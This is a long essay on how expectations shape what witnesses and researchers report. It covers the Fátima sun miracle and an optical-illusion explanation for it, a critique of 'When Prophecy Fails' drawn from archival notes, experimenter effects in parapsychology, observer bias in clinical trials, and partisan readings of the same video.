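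Many of the Buddhists also saw the movement's founder, with the sun as a crystal ball in his abdomen. Followers of the movement often meditate on a Buddha with a crystal sphere in his belly. The figures in the sky differed between Fátima and Bangkok, but each crowd saw figures it already had in mind. Both crowds saw a dim, spinning, colored sun. If people in Bangkok could see it without Catholic beliefs, people at Fátima may not have needed those beliefs to see it either.

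The Thai evidence has weaknesses. When Alexander wrote about it in March 2026, nobody had found newspaper reports from the time. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the sun in the Thai case did not seem to fall toward the earth.

Some people see the effect outside any religious setting. Alexander asked readers who had seen something odd in the sun to write to him. One, from a nonreligious home, had stared at the sun as a child because adults said not to, and usually saw a discolored disk swirling inside a bright outline. Another remembered a silvery, spinning disk, and could exaggerate the spin by shifting their eyes. Because Alexander asked to hear only from people who had seen something, the replies can't be used to estimate how common the effect is. Another reader's very devout mother had joined a crowd in Brazil to watch for a spinning sun, and saw nothing.

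According to a report quoted by a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a skeptics' group set up a telescope with a protective solar filter at Conyers, Georgia, where pilgrims also reported sun miracles. More than 200 people looked at the sun through such filters, and none saw anything unusual. This fits an effect that depends on bright light striking the eye. The evidence would be stronger if the skeptics had recorded whether people beside the telescope were seeing the miracle at the time.

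Unsympathetic witnesses may also have reasons to agree with a crowd. In November 1978 millions of Iranians reported seeing the face of Ayatollah Khomeini in the full moon, and a communist journal endorsed the sighting. Communists had no religious reason to do so, but they wanted to side with the revolution, and people were saying that only "miscreants and bastards" would fail to see the face. Almeida is a better witness than the communists because his colleagues pressured him not to agree with the crowd.

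### Would seeing it oneself settle the matter?

In June 1981 six young people in Medjugorje, a village in Bosnia, said Mary had appeared to them. Some of them still report seeing her every day at 6:40 p.m., and pilgrims often report a spinning sun at about that time. Alexander, an atheist, went there with his wife in April 2026 and described the trip in Astral Codex Ten's *Waiting For The Miracle*.

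Before they left, they argued about what he should do if he saw the miracle. He thought that anyone who saw the sun whirl like a top on a normal day would have to become a Catholic. His wife replied that he already knew of about 500 people who had seen exactly that and found it vivid and convincing, and he had decided that they were hallucinating. His own sighting would raise the count to about 501, so either he should already be a Catholic or seeing the miracle should not make him one.

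Alexander answered that he trusted himself more than the 500. He had once stood awkwardly on a hypnotist's stage while everyone else spun around or honked like geese. Hallucinogenic drugs had given him delusions but no visual hallucinations.

His wife's argument works if the only question is whether the 500 saw a miracle or had an illusion that most people can have. Alexander would then be equally likely to see the sun spin in either case, so his sighting would have a likelihood ratio of 1. But seeing something is not quite the same as receiving one more report of it. He could not know how far other people had exaggerated or misremembered, and his own sighting would show that there was something to see. Suppose he began with the probabilities in the middle column, and would see nothing if the earlier witnesses had only exaggerated:

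| Explanation of the earlier reports | Before he sees it | After he sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration or bad memory | 39% | 0% |
| An illusion that most people can have | 60% | 98.4% |
| A miracle | 1% | 1.6% |

His sighting makes a miracle somewhat more probable, but it raises the probability of an illusion by the same factor. So it should not convert him, as his wife said, though she was wrong that it would add almost nothing.

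Alexander's reply would work if suggestion were the only natural explanation. Suppose suggestion would make him see a spinning sun only one time in 20, while he would certainly see a real one. His sighting would then have a likelihood ratio of 20. But being hard to hypnotize does not protect him from an optical illusion that arises in the retina. If he thought suggestion and such an illusion were equally likely, and the illusion would certainly affect him, the ratio would fall to just under 2.

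### What happened at 6:33

Alexander first tried to collect statistics on who had seen the sun move over Medjugorje. If it really moved, a shopkeeper who had worked there for ten years should have seen it hundreds of times as often as a pilgrim who stayed a week. If religious excitement caused the sightings, pilgrims should see it and shopkeepers should not. But hardly anyone would talk to him. One shopkeeper who had been there for 20 years had never seen anything unusual in the sun, but a handful of interviews cannot settle the question.

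He also planned to test suggestion on his wife by pointing at the sun at 6:35 one evening, in the park behind the church, and shouting that he could see the miracle. At 6:33 she grabbed his shoulder, pointed at the sun and shouted that she could see it.

She told him that the sun was no longer bright or painful to look at, and that it looked like a disc that was changing color and "sort of pulsing, or strobing". Alexander, beside her, saw an ordinary sun behind thin cloud, too bright to look at for more than a few seconds. The afterimages of the sun and the bright clouds ran together oddly, but he would not have noticed this by himself. After about 30 seconds the sun looked normal to her again. Her eyes were streaming, and she had a white spot in the middle of her vision that faded within about five minutes. She called the experience "pretty cool" and did not convert.

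She had no religious stake in seeing the miracle, and some reason not to want to see it, since it might have restarted the argument. But she knew when and where it was supposed to happen. Her sighting therefore shows that the effect can occur without religious commitment, but it doesn't rule out a role for expectation. Her shout did not make Alexander see it, which is evidence against contagious suggestion, but he is only one man and, by his own account, unusually hard to influence.

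### Alexander's explanation

Alexander thinks that several ordinary effects combine.

1. Thin cloud dims the sun enough for people to look at it, though it is still bright enough to affect their eyes. Bright clouds around it make it seem dimmer than it is, as a gray patch looks darker on a white background.
2. People who expect a miracle notice that they can look at the sun, which surprises them, so they keep staring. Alexander supposes that the pale disc appears after about two seconds and the full effect after five to ten.
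3. The sun leaves an afterimage on the retina, which lies directly over the sun and passes through yellow, blue and pink. To the viewer, the sun seems to flash these colors.
4. The eyes constantly make tiny movements of about one degree, twice the width of the sun. They scatter afterimages of different ages around the disc, which look like a pulsing, multicolored halo.
5. Strong light disturbs color vision, so the whole landscape may seem tinted.

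The last step is meant to explain testimony from Fátima such as José Garrett's. He wrote that everything turned the color of amethyst. He feared for his eyes, so he turned his back to the sun, covered his eyes and opened them again, but the landscape was still purple. Later everything turned yellow. Some medical conditions do make people see the world in one color, but the study that Alexander cites links the kind caused by sunlight to people with missing or artificial lenses, and the color they see is usually red. Alexander has to suppose that long staring can do something similar, in several colors, to healthy eyes.

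He also admits he cannot explain the spinning. A plain disc looks the same whether or not it turns. A patchy halo could visibly turn, but that does not explain why it would seem to. He suggests that the visual system tends to interpret complicated circular patterns as rotating, and calls this a "non-explanation". At Medjugorje people more often describe pulsing, as his wife did, and 10 to 20 percent of the Fátima witnesses did not mention spinning. Perhaps someone at Fátima compared the flickering halo to a firework wheel and others adopted the comparison. But some of his readers saw the sun spin as children, without anyone suggesting it to them.

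### Muse's objections

Muse raises the most serious objection, which is that a sun bright enough to cause strange effects would have been too bright for a whole crowd to watch without pain. Alexander replies that a narrow range of brightness, at around 10,000 nits, could cause the effects without the pain.

His numbers are inconsistent. The midday sun is about a billion nits. By the estimate he relies on, the thickest cloud that would leave the sun's edge sharp lets through about 5 percent of the light. That leaves 50 million nits, which is 5,000 times his figure of 10,000. A sheet of white paper in full sunlight is brighter than his figure, and it does not appear to spin.

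The experience of Alexander's wife answers Muse better than his arithmetic does. Looking at the sun did not hurt her, but it left her with streaming eyes and a spot in her vision, so a person can stare comfortably at a sun bright enough to affect the retina. But Alexander, standing next to her, could not. At Fátima, nearly everyone who left an account found the sun easy to look at, and nobody is known to have described a spot like hers. Alexander suggests that the air after the rainstorm dimmed the sun unusually well, which is possible but only a guess.

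Muse also points to people who saw the miracle from other places. Alexander replies that many of them had heard the prediction and were watching the sky, under the same weather system. A few reports came from as far away as Lisbon. If a real light had been visible there, much of the city should have seen it, whereas an illusion would affect only the few who happened to stare at the sun. Alexander's reply is a good answer for the villagers with their blackened glass, but a weaker one for a poet on the coast who said he had forgotten the prediction. However, a writer recorded the poet's account secondhand, almost 20 years later.

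Some witnesses reported that their soaked clothes dried within minutes, and others said they saw colors on the people around them without looking at the sun. Alexander's explanation covers neither report, and he attributes both to the errors of excited witnesses, who often add details to a real event. That may be correct, but it means he trusts the testimony where it fits his explanation and distrusts it elsewhere. His defense is that almost everyone reported the strange sun and far fewer reported the rest.

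The timing still needs explaining. Alexander saw suitable conditions once in three days at Medjugorje, and again in California a week or two after the trip, when his wife saw the whole effect a second time. He estimates that such conditions occur every few days to every few weeks. If they occur on one day in ten, they had a one in ten chance of falling on the promised day, so the coincidence favors a miracle by at most 10 to 1. People fail to notice such days because they rarely stare at the sun. However, he also suggests that Fátima was more dramatic than Medjugorje because the conditions there were perfect, and the rarer perfect conditions are, the larger the coincidence. The calculation also leaves out any announced miracles at which crowds saw nothing.

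### What a reluctant witness can rule out

The reviewer of the Muse debate concluded in *Are The Fatima Children Unprecedented?* that the case for a miracle fails on closer inspection. There is now good evidence that some people see a dim, pulsing, colored sun without a miracle and without wanting one, whether or not Alexander has found the right illusion.

Religious belief could still have made Fátima possible. It brought tens of thousands of people to one field and gave them a reason to keep looking up. Expectation helped people name what they saw, as Saint Joseph in Portugal and as the founder of a Buddhist movement in Bangkok. But staring at the sun would have affected Almeida's eyes in much the same way as a pilgrim's.

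Because Almeida was a reluctant witness, his account makes it very unlikely that devout peasants invented the dull silver sun. It does little to rule out an illusion, since one that depends on light and eyes would affect skeptics too. Reports from a hundred more skeptics would not help, because the same illusion could explain them all.

A defender of the miracle, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, listed signs of reliable testimony, including statements against the witness's own bias, broad rather than fine detail, and closeness in time to the event. The report from Alexander's wife has all three. She had no wish to see a miracle, and she described the main features of what she saw while it was happening. Her report is excellent evidence that the sun looked strange to her, but the man beside her could see that it had not changed.

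Alexander's explanation may also account for the days when Pius XII looked up and the sun only dazzled him. If the effect depends on a narrow range of cloud conditions, a difference too slight for him to notice could have prevented it. But until someone measures the sun's brightness while people are seeing the effect, anyone could explain away any failure by saying the cloud was wrong.

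## Researchers whose theory predicted what they reported

Scientists often report what their theory predicted. As with the astronomers who expected the eclipse, this alone is no reason to doubt them. But a scientist can be as committed to a theory as a pilgrim is to a miracle, and may have built a career on it. Scientists are easier to check than most witnesses because they usually keep notes and describe their methods, so other people can sometimes find out how the expected result came about.

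### The flood that never came

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, believed that beings from space were sending her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. One message warned that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December. Flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's student health center, and his wife Lillian.

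The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter read about the prediction in a newspaper and saw a chance to test a theory. They thought that people who were deeply committed to a belief, and had other believers around them, would keep it even after events proved it wrong, and would try harder to convert others because each convert would reassure them. Festinger developed the idea into his theory of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts.

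The three researchers joined the group by pretending to believe, and they paid several observers to do the same. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, they and their observers made up about a third of the membership.

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Riecken and Schachter reported what they had predicted. They wrote that the group had made little effort to attract followers before the date and had turned away most reporters. When no saucer came, Martin received a message early on 21 December saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members then contacted the newspapers themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve, in case the saucers were only late. The book became a classic, and some New Testament scholars used its theory to explain why the first Christians preached so eagerly after the death of Jesus.

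Researchers who studied other failed prophecies generally did not see the same increase in preaching. In 1962 Hardyck and Braden described a Pentecostal group that did not start preaching widely after its prophecy failed. Two later studies found that Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after their predictions failed.

### The case against *When Prophecy Fails*

Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar trained in political science, went through Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), he argued that the central claims of *When Prophecy Fails* are false and that its authors knew it.

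Kelly first shows that the group was looking for followers months before the flood date. In the spring of 1954, Martin wrote down messages in which the aliens told her to spread the news. That August, Charles Laughead sent her prophecy to more than 50 editors and publishers. According to the book, apparently none of them published it, but Roundhouse, a saucer magazine, printed it in September and a sequel in October. In their own notes, the researchers describe Martin complaining that the police were watching her because of her work with high school students. In another note, Festinger and Schachter called the followers' talk with five teenage boys "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids".

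Some of this evidence helps Kelly less than it seems to. Riecken wrote on 18 December that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". By then the saucers had already failed to arrive once, so Festinger and his colleagues could say that disappointment had begun to cause the proselytizing. Kelly answers that they moved the starting point to suit their theory. He compares two strangers who came to the house. In early December Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and Festinger and his colleagues did not treat this as a serious attempt to convert anyone. On 18 December Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, and they used this to illustrate the group's new energy. The letters and messages from before December are Kelly's best evidence because they avoid the problem of timing.

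The calls to the newspapers were still a real change in behavior, but they would have been likely even if the theory were false. Until 21 December the members thought they were about to leave the planet. They were busy removing metal from their clothes and practicing a password, and the press was making fun of them. Once they knew they were staying, they had a reason to give their side of the story.

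The believers' later views are harder to establish. Martin told the editor of a saucer magazine in 1955 that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Charles Laughead suggested to the same editor that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly says that Martin recanted, but both remarks could equally be attempts to save the prophecy by giving it a new meaning, which is close to what Festinger predicted. Martin's later activities give Kelly better evidence. She went on channeling messages for decades under the name Sister Thedra, and her followers compiled 24 volumes of teachings, none of which describes the flood prediction or defends the message that called it off.

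The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how the Laugheads' and Martin's belief in UFOs deepened even though the prophecy failed. Kelly answers that they already believed in saucers before the prophecy, and that the test concerned the prophecy. This seems right, since Festinger and his colleagues did not count it as a failure of reason that the Millerites, Christians who had expected Jesus to return in 1844, stayed Christian. A blogger at Discover who had read only the original book also noticed that the group broke up within weeks, and found little evidence that anyone but Martin believed for more than a few days.

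### Brother Henry

The notes also show how much the researchers influenced the people they were observing. Martin's group took Riecken for someone of great spiritual importance and called him "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken pressed members to admit the prophecy had failed, and mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it. When he walked out, Charles Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied with a long speech, saying he had given up nearly everything and "can't afford to doubt".

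Riecken thanked him for saying just what he had been looking for, then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing. The result was the message that called off the flood.

Elizabeth Williams, one of the paid observers, introduced herself to the Laugheads with an invented dream in which a glowing man rescued her from a flood. She later pretended to receive messages from space. Williams and another observer had come because of the newspaper article and were lying, but Martin heard about their mysterious arrival and, according to the notes, took their stories as independent confirmation of her beliefs.

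Riecken's encouragement probably helped the group to go on believing, so the book cannot show that they would have done so by themselves. A column from the Association for Psychological Science judged that the observers probably had only a minor effect, and that their "studied neutrality" might even have dampened the group's enthusiasm, but that is hard to maintain after reading Riecken's notes. The group's quick collapse is more telling because it happened despite his help.

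### Which claims other people can check

Kelly had expectations too. He told The Debrief that "alarm bells went off" when he first read the book. He submitted his paper in September 2024, and Festinger's papers became available only in early 2025, according to an article excerpted by Bunk, a history website. So he had probably made up his mind about the book before he saw the notes. In the same year he published another paper arguing that failed prophecies usually destroy religious groups, so his theory also predicted what he found.

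His readers can do something about this, because he put redacted copies of the archival documents online.

| Claim | Main evidence | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The group sought followers beforehand | Saucer magazines from 1954 and the researchers' notes | Yes, the magazines don't depend on Kelly at all |
| The researchers influenced the group | Their own notes | Yes, from the copies |
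| Martin gave up the prophecy | A 1955 interview and her later silence | Partly, since the interview is ambiguous |
| The other followers stopped believing | The group's breakup and a few remarks | Hardly, since most are known only by pseudonyms |
| The authors knew their claims were false | Differences between the notes and the book | The differences yes, the authors' beliefs no |

Kelly had ChatGPT transcribe one document, a message in which Martin called Riecken God's favorite son, because he found the handwriting so hard to read. A transcription error would matter little, because other notes also describe Riecken's high standing. Kelly also told the reporter quoted by Bunk that the researchers had briefly broken into Martin's house. He left that out of his paper, so readers have less evidence for judging the claim.

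Kelly sometimes claims more than his quotations support. Riecken wrote that he had precipitated "quite a scene" inside the house, which Kelly summarizes as an admission that he had "precipitated" the climactic events of the study. Kelly also states that Riecken made up messages from space to influence what happened that night. The notes Kelly quotes show Riecken faking a crisis of faith and a recovery, which was manipulative, but they don't show him delivering any message. Although Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false, he accepts that the members acted for several days as if they still believed.

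### Misreading or misreporting

Some of the book's errors could be honest. A psychologist who expects recruiting to begin after a disappointment may sincerely see the cemetery salesman's visit as a polite conversation and the sergeant's as an attempt at conversion. Rabin and Schrag's model describes this kind of misreading. The authors may also not have known that a small saucer magazine had printed Laughead's letter.

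Their account of their own conduct is different. They wrote that they had influenced the group as little as they could, although Riecken had recorded what he did that night. They also wrote in the book that a believer named Mark had a sealed box of Martin's prophecies, and that his faith was so firm he would not break the seal even to get back his own papers. According to the notes, Riecken had examined the box, put a magical "Seal of Protection" on it himself and given it to one of the paid observers. Unless the authors mixed up two people or two occasions, they invented evidence for their theory.

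A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), Festinger left out the doubters. The earlier book had described several followers who drifted away before the last deadline. He now wrote that the group "believed completely" and that its conviction did not appear to waver.

In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter pointed out that Kelly shows Festinger and his colleagues interfered more than they admitted, but offers little evidence that they knew their main conclusion was false. That is a fair reading, since people can lie about their methods and still believe their result. The same commenter added that, if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues made a prediction, saw it fail and then spread their theory with great success, which makes them a better example of that theory than Martin was. Another commenter objected that publishing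 something you know to be false to advance your career is quite different from clinging to a belief. Which commenter is right depends on what the three men believed, and nobody has found a document that settles it.

Whether the authors fooled themselves or only their readers matters less to a reader deciding how strong the book is as evidence. If they would have written much the same book whatever the group had done, its likelihood ratio is near 1 in either case.

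The theory does not depend on the book. In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), reposted from Psychology Today, the psychologists Cindy and Eddie Harmon-Jones reply that thousands of experiments have tested it since. In a 1975 study, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God afterward believed more strongly in his divinity. They add that the theory never predicted that believers would double down every time or forever. This defends the theory well but not the book, which had described the faith of Martin and the Laugheads as "firm, unshaken and lasting".

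### A skeptic and a believer in the same laboratory

We can't repeat the events of December 1954 with different observers, but we can repeat an experiment. If a believer and a skeptic follow the same procedure, any difference between their results may show what their beliefs contributed. Richard Wiseman, the skeptic who ran the séance experiments, did this with Marilyn Schlitz, a parapsychologist who believes in psychic ability. Each had already tested whether people can sense an unseen person staring at them. Schlitz had found evidence that they can, and Wiseman had found none.

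*Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* (Wiseman and Schlitz, 1997) describes an attempt to find out why. Both researchers worked in Wiseman's laboratory in England, with the same equipment and the same pool of volunteers, mostly psychology students, and each tested 16 people. The volunteer sat alone in a room with a video camera, while the experimenter sat at a screen in another room about 20 meters away. For 16 periods of 30 seconds the experimenter stared at the volunteer's image, and for another 16 the experimenter ignored it. Electrodes on the volunteer's fingers recorded the electrical activity of the skin, which changes when a person becomes more alert.

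Schlitz's volunteers showed more activity when she was staring (p = .04), but Wiseman's did not (p = .64). In a direct comparison, a difference that large between the two groups would turn up by chance about one time in six (p = .17), which is weak support for the common description of a skeptic and a believer getting opposite results from the same experiment. If nobody can sense a stare, at least one of two such experiments will produce a result as striking as Schlitz's about 8 percent of the time.

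The procedure also rules out the most obvious ways belief could have affected the result. A computer recorded the measurements, so Schlitz could not have misread them in favor of her theory. The volunteers did not know when she was staring, so a warm welcome might have relaxed them or raised their hopes, but it could not have made them more alert in the half-minutes when she stared than in the others.

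The study's controls had some gaps. Wiseman and Schlitz did not assign volunteers to experimenters at random, and most volunteers went to whoever was free. Each experimenter could choose any sheet from a folder of sheets listing the order of the trials. Wiseman and Schlitz also acknowledged that one of them could in principle have cheated by substituting false data, although they found no sign of it.

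Schlitz's volunteers expressed more belief in psychic powers than Wiseman's on a questionnaire they filled in after meeting the experimenter (p = .072), perhaps because each experimenter had unintentionally encouraged volunteers to agree with them. Such encouragement would matter a great deal in a study where the volunteers' answers were the result, such as one that asked people whether a prayer had helped.

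A second joint study, published in 1999, again gave a significant result for Schlitz and not for Wiseman. If there was no effect, and both studies used the usual cutoff of .05, chance would give Schlitz a significant result in both only about once in 400 times. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Experimenter Effects in Psi Research*, the first two studies could not show whether the results depended on who greeted the volunteers or who stared at them, because the same person did both. Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues separated the two jobs in the third study, and neither the greeter nor the starer made a significant difference. In *Of two minds* (2006), they considered the possibility that this result was correct and people cannot sense a distant stare.

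Some parapsychologists concluded from the series that believers bring out psychic ability in the people they test and skeptics suppress it. The Center for Inquiry (2000), an American skeptics' organization, published an article objecting that such an influence would be at least as mysterious as the staring effect it was supposed to explain. It would also excuse any skeptic's failure to find the effect. A simpler explanation in the article for why believers seem to succeed more often is that researchers may leave unsuccessful experiments unpublished. That could well distort the published record as a whole, but it does not explain the joint studies, because each experimenter knew about all the other's sessions.

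Wiseman's failure to find anything is weak evidence too. With 16 volunteers, he could easily have missed a small effect, so a skeptic who cites his half of the study as proof that the effect doesn't exist makes the same mistake as a believer who cites only Schlitz's half.

### How much difference blinding makes

Medical researchers have measured the effect of an observer's knowledge on a much larger scale. In many trials, someone has to judge whether each patient has improved. An assessor who knows which patients had the new treatment may hope or expect them to do better. Some trials have had two sets of assessors judge the same outcome in the same patients, with only one set knowing who had the new treatment.

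Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 trials of this kind, with 4,391 patients, for *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012). Most of the outcomes required a subjective judgment, such as how well a patient could function. Assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received exaggerated its effect by 36 percent on average. Their odds ratios (the odds of a bad outcome with the new treatment divided by the odds without it) were on average 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors.

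The bias came from very few patients, a median of 3 percent. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed about 78 percent of cases in the typical trial, and most of their disagreements cancelled out. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and blinded assessors find that 20 recovered in each, so the treatment did nothing. An unblinded assessor counts three more recoveries among treated patients and three fewer in the control group. With 23 recoveries against 17, the treatment now seems to cut the odds of staying ill by 31 percent. The unblinded assessor differed from the blinded assessors on only 6 of 200 patients, and would probably feel, with some justification, that they had been careful.

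Later work has supported the finding. Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, including Hróbjartsson, compared assessors in 66 trials with 9,451 patients and found an average exaggeration of 29 percent. The bias was larger in non-drug trials and in industry-funded trials. For outcomes on a rating scale, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives an average exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations, which could look like a small but useful benefit.

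The large MetaBLIND study of 2020 found little average difference between trials with blinded assessors and trials without them, which seems to contradict all this. But it compared different trials with each other, as *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* points out, so other differences between the trials could have hidden the bias or imitated it. Hróbjartsson had already warned, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, that trials that call themselves double-blind may also be larger and better run in other ways. Such differences can't affect the comparison when two assessors judge the same patient in the same trial.

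The kind of outcome also matters, because an assessor who hopes a drug works can more easily misjudge a patient's mood than whether the patient died. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that blinding assessors had a negligible effect (a ratio of 1.01) when researchers pooled subjective and objective outcomes in comparisons between trials. Cancer trials, where doctors often judge tumors from scans, give mixed results. In one study, local doctors' estimate of how many tumors shrank was 17.5 percent higher than a central review's, but two other studies found no overestimate.

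An average near zero can also conceal opposite biases. Some assessors may favor the new treatment and others the old one they are used to.

The comparisons within trials also have weaknesses. Researchers arrange two sets of assessors mainly when they suspect that bias will be a problem, so these trials may not be typical. The assessors may also differ in other ways, for example if the unblinded ones are the patients' own doctors and the blinded ones see only a video. So the 29 or 36 percent is good evidence that knowing the treatment affects assessments that require judgment, but subtracting it from the result of every unblinded trial would be a mistake. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of both kinds of comparison, also treats the evidence from within trials as more certain.

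To remove differences between assessors and between patients, Tuyttens and colleagues (2014) had students score the same footage of farm animals more than once and gave them false information about what they were watching. The students saw friendlier behavior in pigs when they thought the animals had been bred for it, and more panting in cattle when they thought the weather was hotter. Like the viewers of the schoolgirl video, they had nothing to gain from either answer. Their expectations changed what they recorded, even though counting friendly acts seems like simple observation.

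Blinding outside assessors doesn't help when patients assess their own outcomes. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that 44 of 52 trials reported blinding whoever judged the outcome. But half of the 52 relied on questionnaires that patients filled in about themselves, and patients generally know whether they have been seeing a therapist. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* quotes a figure for how much patients who know their treatment exaggerate its benefits: 0.56 standard deviations, more than twice the figure for outside assessors using rating scales. The Mozambique prayer study was open to bias from both patients and assessors.

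### Experiments that both sides design

Blinding helps keep observers' expectations from affecting a study's results, but it doesn't stop researchers from choosing a favorable test or explaining away the result afterward. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together and settle in advance what each result would mean. Wiseman and Schlitz's experiments were an early example.

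The Transparent Psi Project (2023) used this approach to test one of the best-known claims in parapsychology. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students could guess which of two on-screen curtains would hide an erotic picture, before a computer randomly chose its position. They were right 53.07 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues repeated the experiment in several laboratories, using a design that a panel of believers and skeptics had agreed on. The software immediately sent each guess to a public archive so nobody could quietly drop a bad session, and outside auditors checked the work. The more than 2,000 participants guessed right 49.89 percent of the time.

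If a skeptic working alone had reported the same number, believers could have suspected a careless procedure or missing data. Here the believers had accepted the test before anyone knew the result. They could still say that skeptical experimenters had spoiled the effect, but they would be abandoning a design that people on their own side had approved.

Psychologists had no such agreement when they repeated a classic dissonance experiment in many laboratories in 2024. Students wrote essays in favor of something they opposed, such as higher tuition fees. They changed their opinions to fit their essays, as the theory predicts, but having a choice made no difference, which the theory does not predict. The Harmon-Joneses object in QOSHE that even the students in the "low choice" group felt fairly free to refuse, so the experiment did not really test the prediction about choice. They also suggest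 that researchers who expect a repeat to fail can do many small things, knowingly or not, to make it fail.

Both objections may be correct. But the Harmon-Joneses have worked on dissonance for years, and they raised these objections after seeing the result. If they had agreed beforehand on how unfree the low-choice students had to feel for the test to be valid, readers could now tell whether the experiment or the theory had failed.

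Committing to predictions in advance does not always end a dispute. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two leading theories of consciousness, after supporters of each had committed to different predictions about brain activity. Researchers attached to neither theory collected the data from 256 people. Some of each theory's predictions held, but important ones failed. Supporters of both kept defending their theories, but they had to do so against their own failed predictions.

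## Partisans judging the same evidence

Disputes about a séance or a laboratory are often about what happened in a room where few people were present. But with a film or a published study, people with opposite commitments can examine the same evidence, and researchers can compare their answers.

In 1951 Princeton and Dartmouth played a rough game of American football, and the two colleges disagreed about who was to blame. Hastorf and Cantril showed students from both colleges a film of the game and asked them to mark every breach of the rules (*They Saw a Game*, 1954). Dartmouth students counted an average of 4.3 breaches by Dartmouth's team, and Princeton students counted 9.8. The two groups nearly agreed about Princeton's team, with Dartmouth students counting 4.4 and Princeton students 4.2. The study had no independent count, so it can't establish who was wrong about Dartmouth.

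### One video, two protests

In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) showed viewers the same video but led them to believe different things about what it showed. Kahan describes the experiment in the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see “They Saw a Protest”*. Viewers acted as jurors in a lawsuit that protesters had brought against the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police claimed that the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked the way into a building. The protesters said they had only argued passionately. Both sides agreed that the video was the key evidence.

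Half of the viewers read that the protesters opposed abortion and were standing outside an abortion clinic. The other half read that the protesters opposed the rule that then barred openly gay people from the US military, and were outside a campus recruitment center. The footage came from a 2009 visit to Cambridge, Massachusetts, by the Westboro Baptist Church, a small group known for its anti-gay pickets. The visit drew a large counterdemonstration. The researchers picked scenes that could fit either story. In a pretest, judges and lawyers believed whichever story they heard.

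Kahan and colleagues sorted viewers by two scales. One runs from hierarchical (comfortable with traditional ranks and roles) to egalitarian. The other, from individualist to communitarian, measures how far a person puts the group's needs ahead of individual freedom. The table gives the share of each group who saw the protesters blocking people.

| Viewer's outlook | "Abortion clinic" | "Recruitment center" |
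|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% |

Both hierarchical groups saw more blocking when they thought the protesters were defending gay soldiers, and both egalitarian groups saw more when they thought the protesters opposed abortion. Answers about whether protesters had screamed in people's faces followed a similar pattern.

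These percentages limit how much evidence one viewer's report could provide. If the protesters blocked nobody, 74 percent of hierarchical communitarians made a false report in the recruitment-center version, so the likelihood ratio of such a report cannot exceed 1.4. In the abortion-clinic version, the limit is 2.6. For egalitarian individualists, the limits are 2.2 in the recruitment-center version and 1.3 in the abortion-clinic version. A lawyer who knew only that a juror was "biased" would not know which way to adjust, because the same juror leaned in opposite directions depending on the protesters' cause.

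Some of the disagreement may be about what the law's words mean. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the law in the case prohibited interfering with, obstructing, intimidating or threatening people at the building. Two viewers could see a protester standing in the same spot and disagree about whether that counts as obstruction. People do apply different standards to protesters they like. In *Double Standards in Judging Collective Action* (2025), Reimer, Branković and colleagues asked 2,776 people which tactics were acceptable, such as blocking a road. Progressives accepted more tactics when they shared the protesters' cause. Conservatives did the same to some extent for protests about abortion, but they found tactics equally unacceptable whether protesters supported or opposed defunding the police. Because participants judged descriptions of tactics, differences in what they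 saw can't explain these results.

When a task leaves little room for interpretation, partisans see much the same thing. Roush, Sood and Theodoridis gave a national sample of Americans simple visual tasks and found that partisan bias was generally small. This fits Keren's observation that people show little bias in simple visual judgments.

Training can also help, at least within the work it prepares people for. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public the same problems about how to interpret a law. Members of the public split according to their outlooks, and law students did so less strongly. Judges and lawyers did not, although the judges were as divided as everyone else about climate change and marijuana. The problems tested legal reasoning, so they don't show whether a judge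 would see the protest video more accurately than a juror.

### The shooting of Renee Good

In January 2026, a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. Bystanders' videos spread at once, and 82 percent of voters polled for Quinnipiac University's *Majority of Voters Think Fatal Shooting of Minneapolis Woman by ICE Agent* (2026) said they had seen one. *Majority of Americans say ICE agent's shooting of Good was unjustified* (Guskin, 2026) reports that more than nine in ten Democrats in that poll thought the shooting was unjustified, while more than three-quarters of Republicans thought it was justified.

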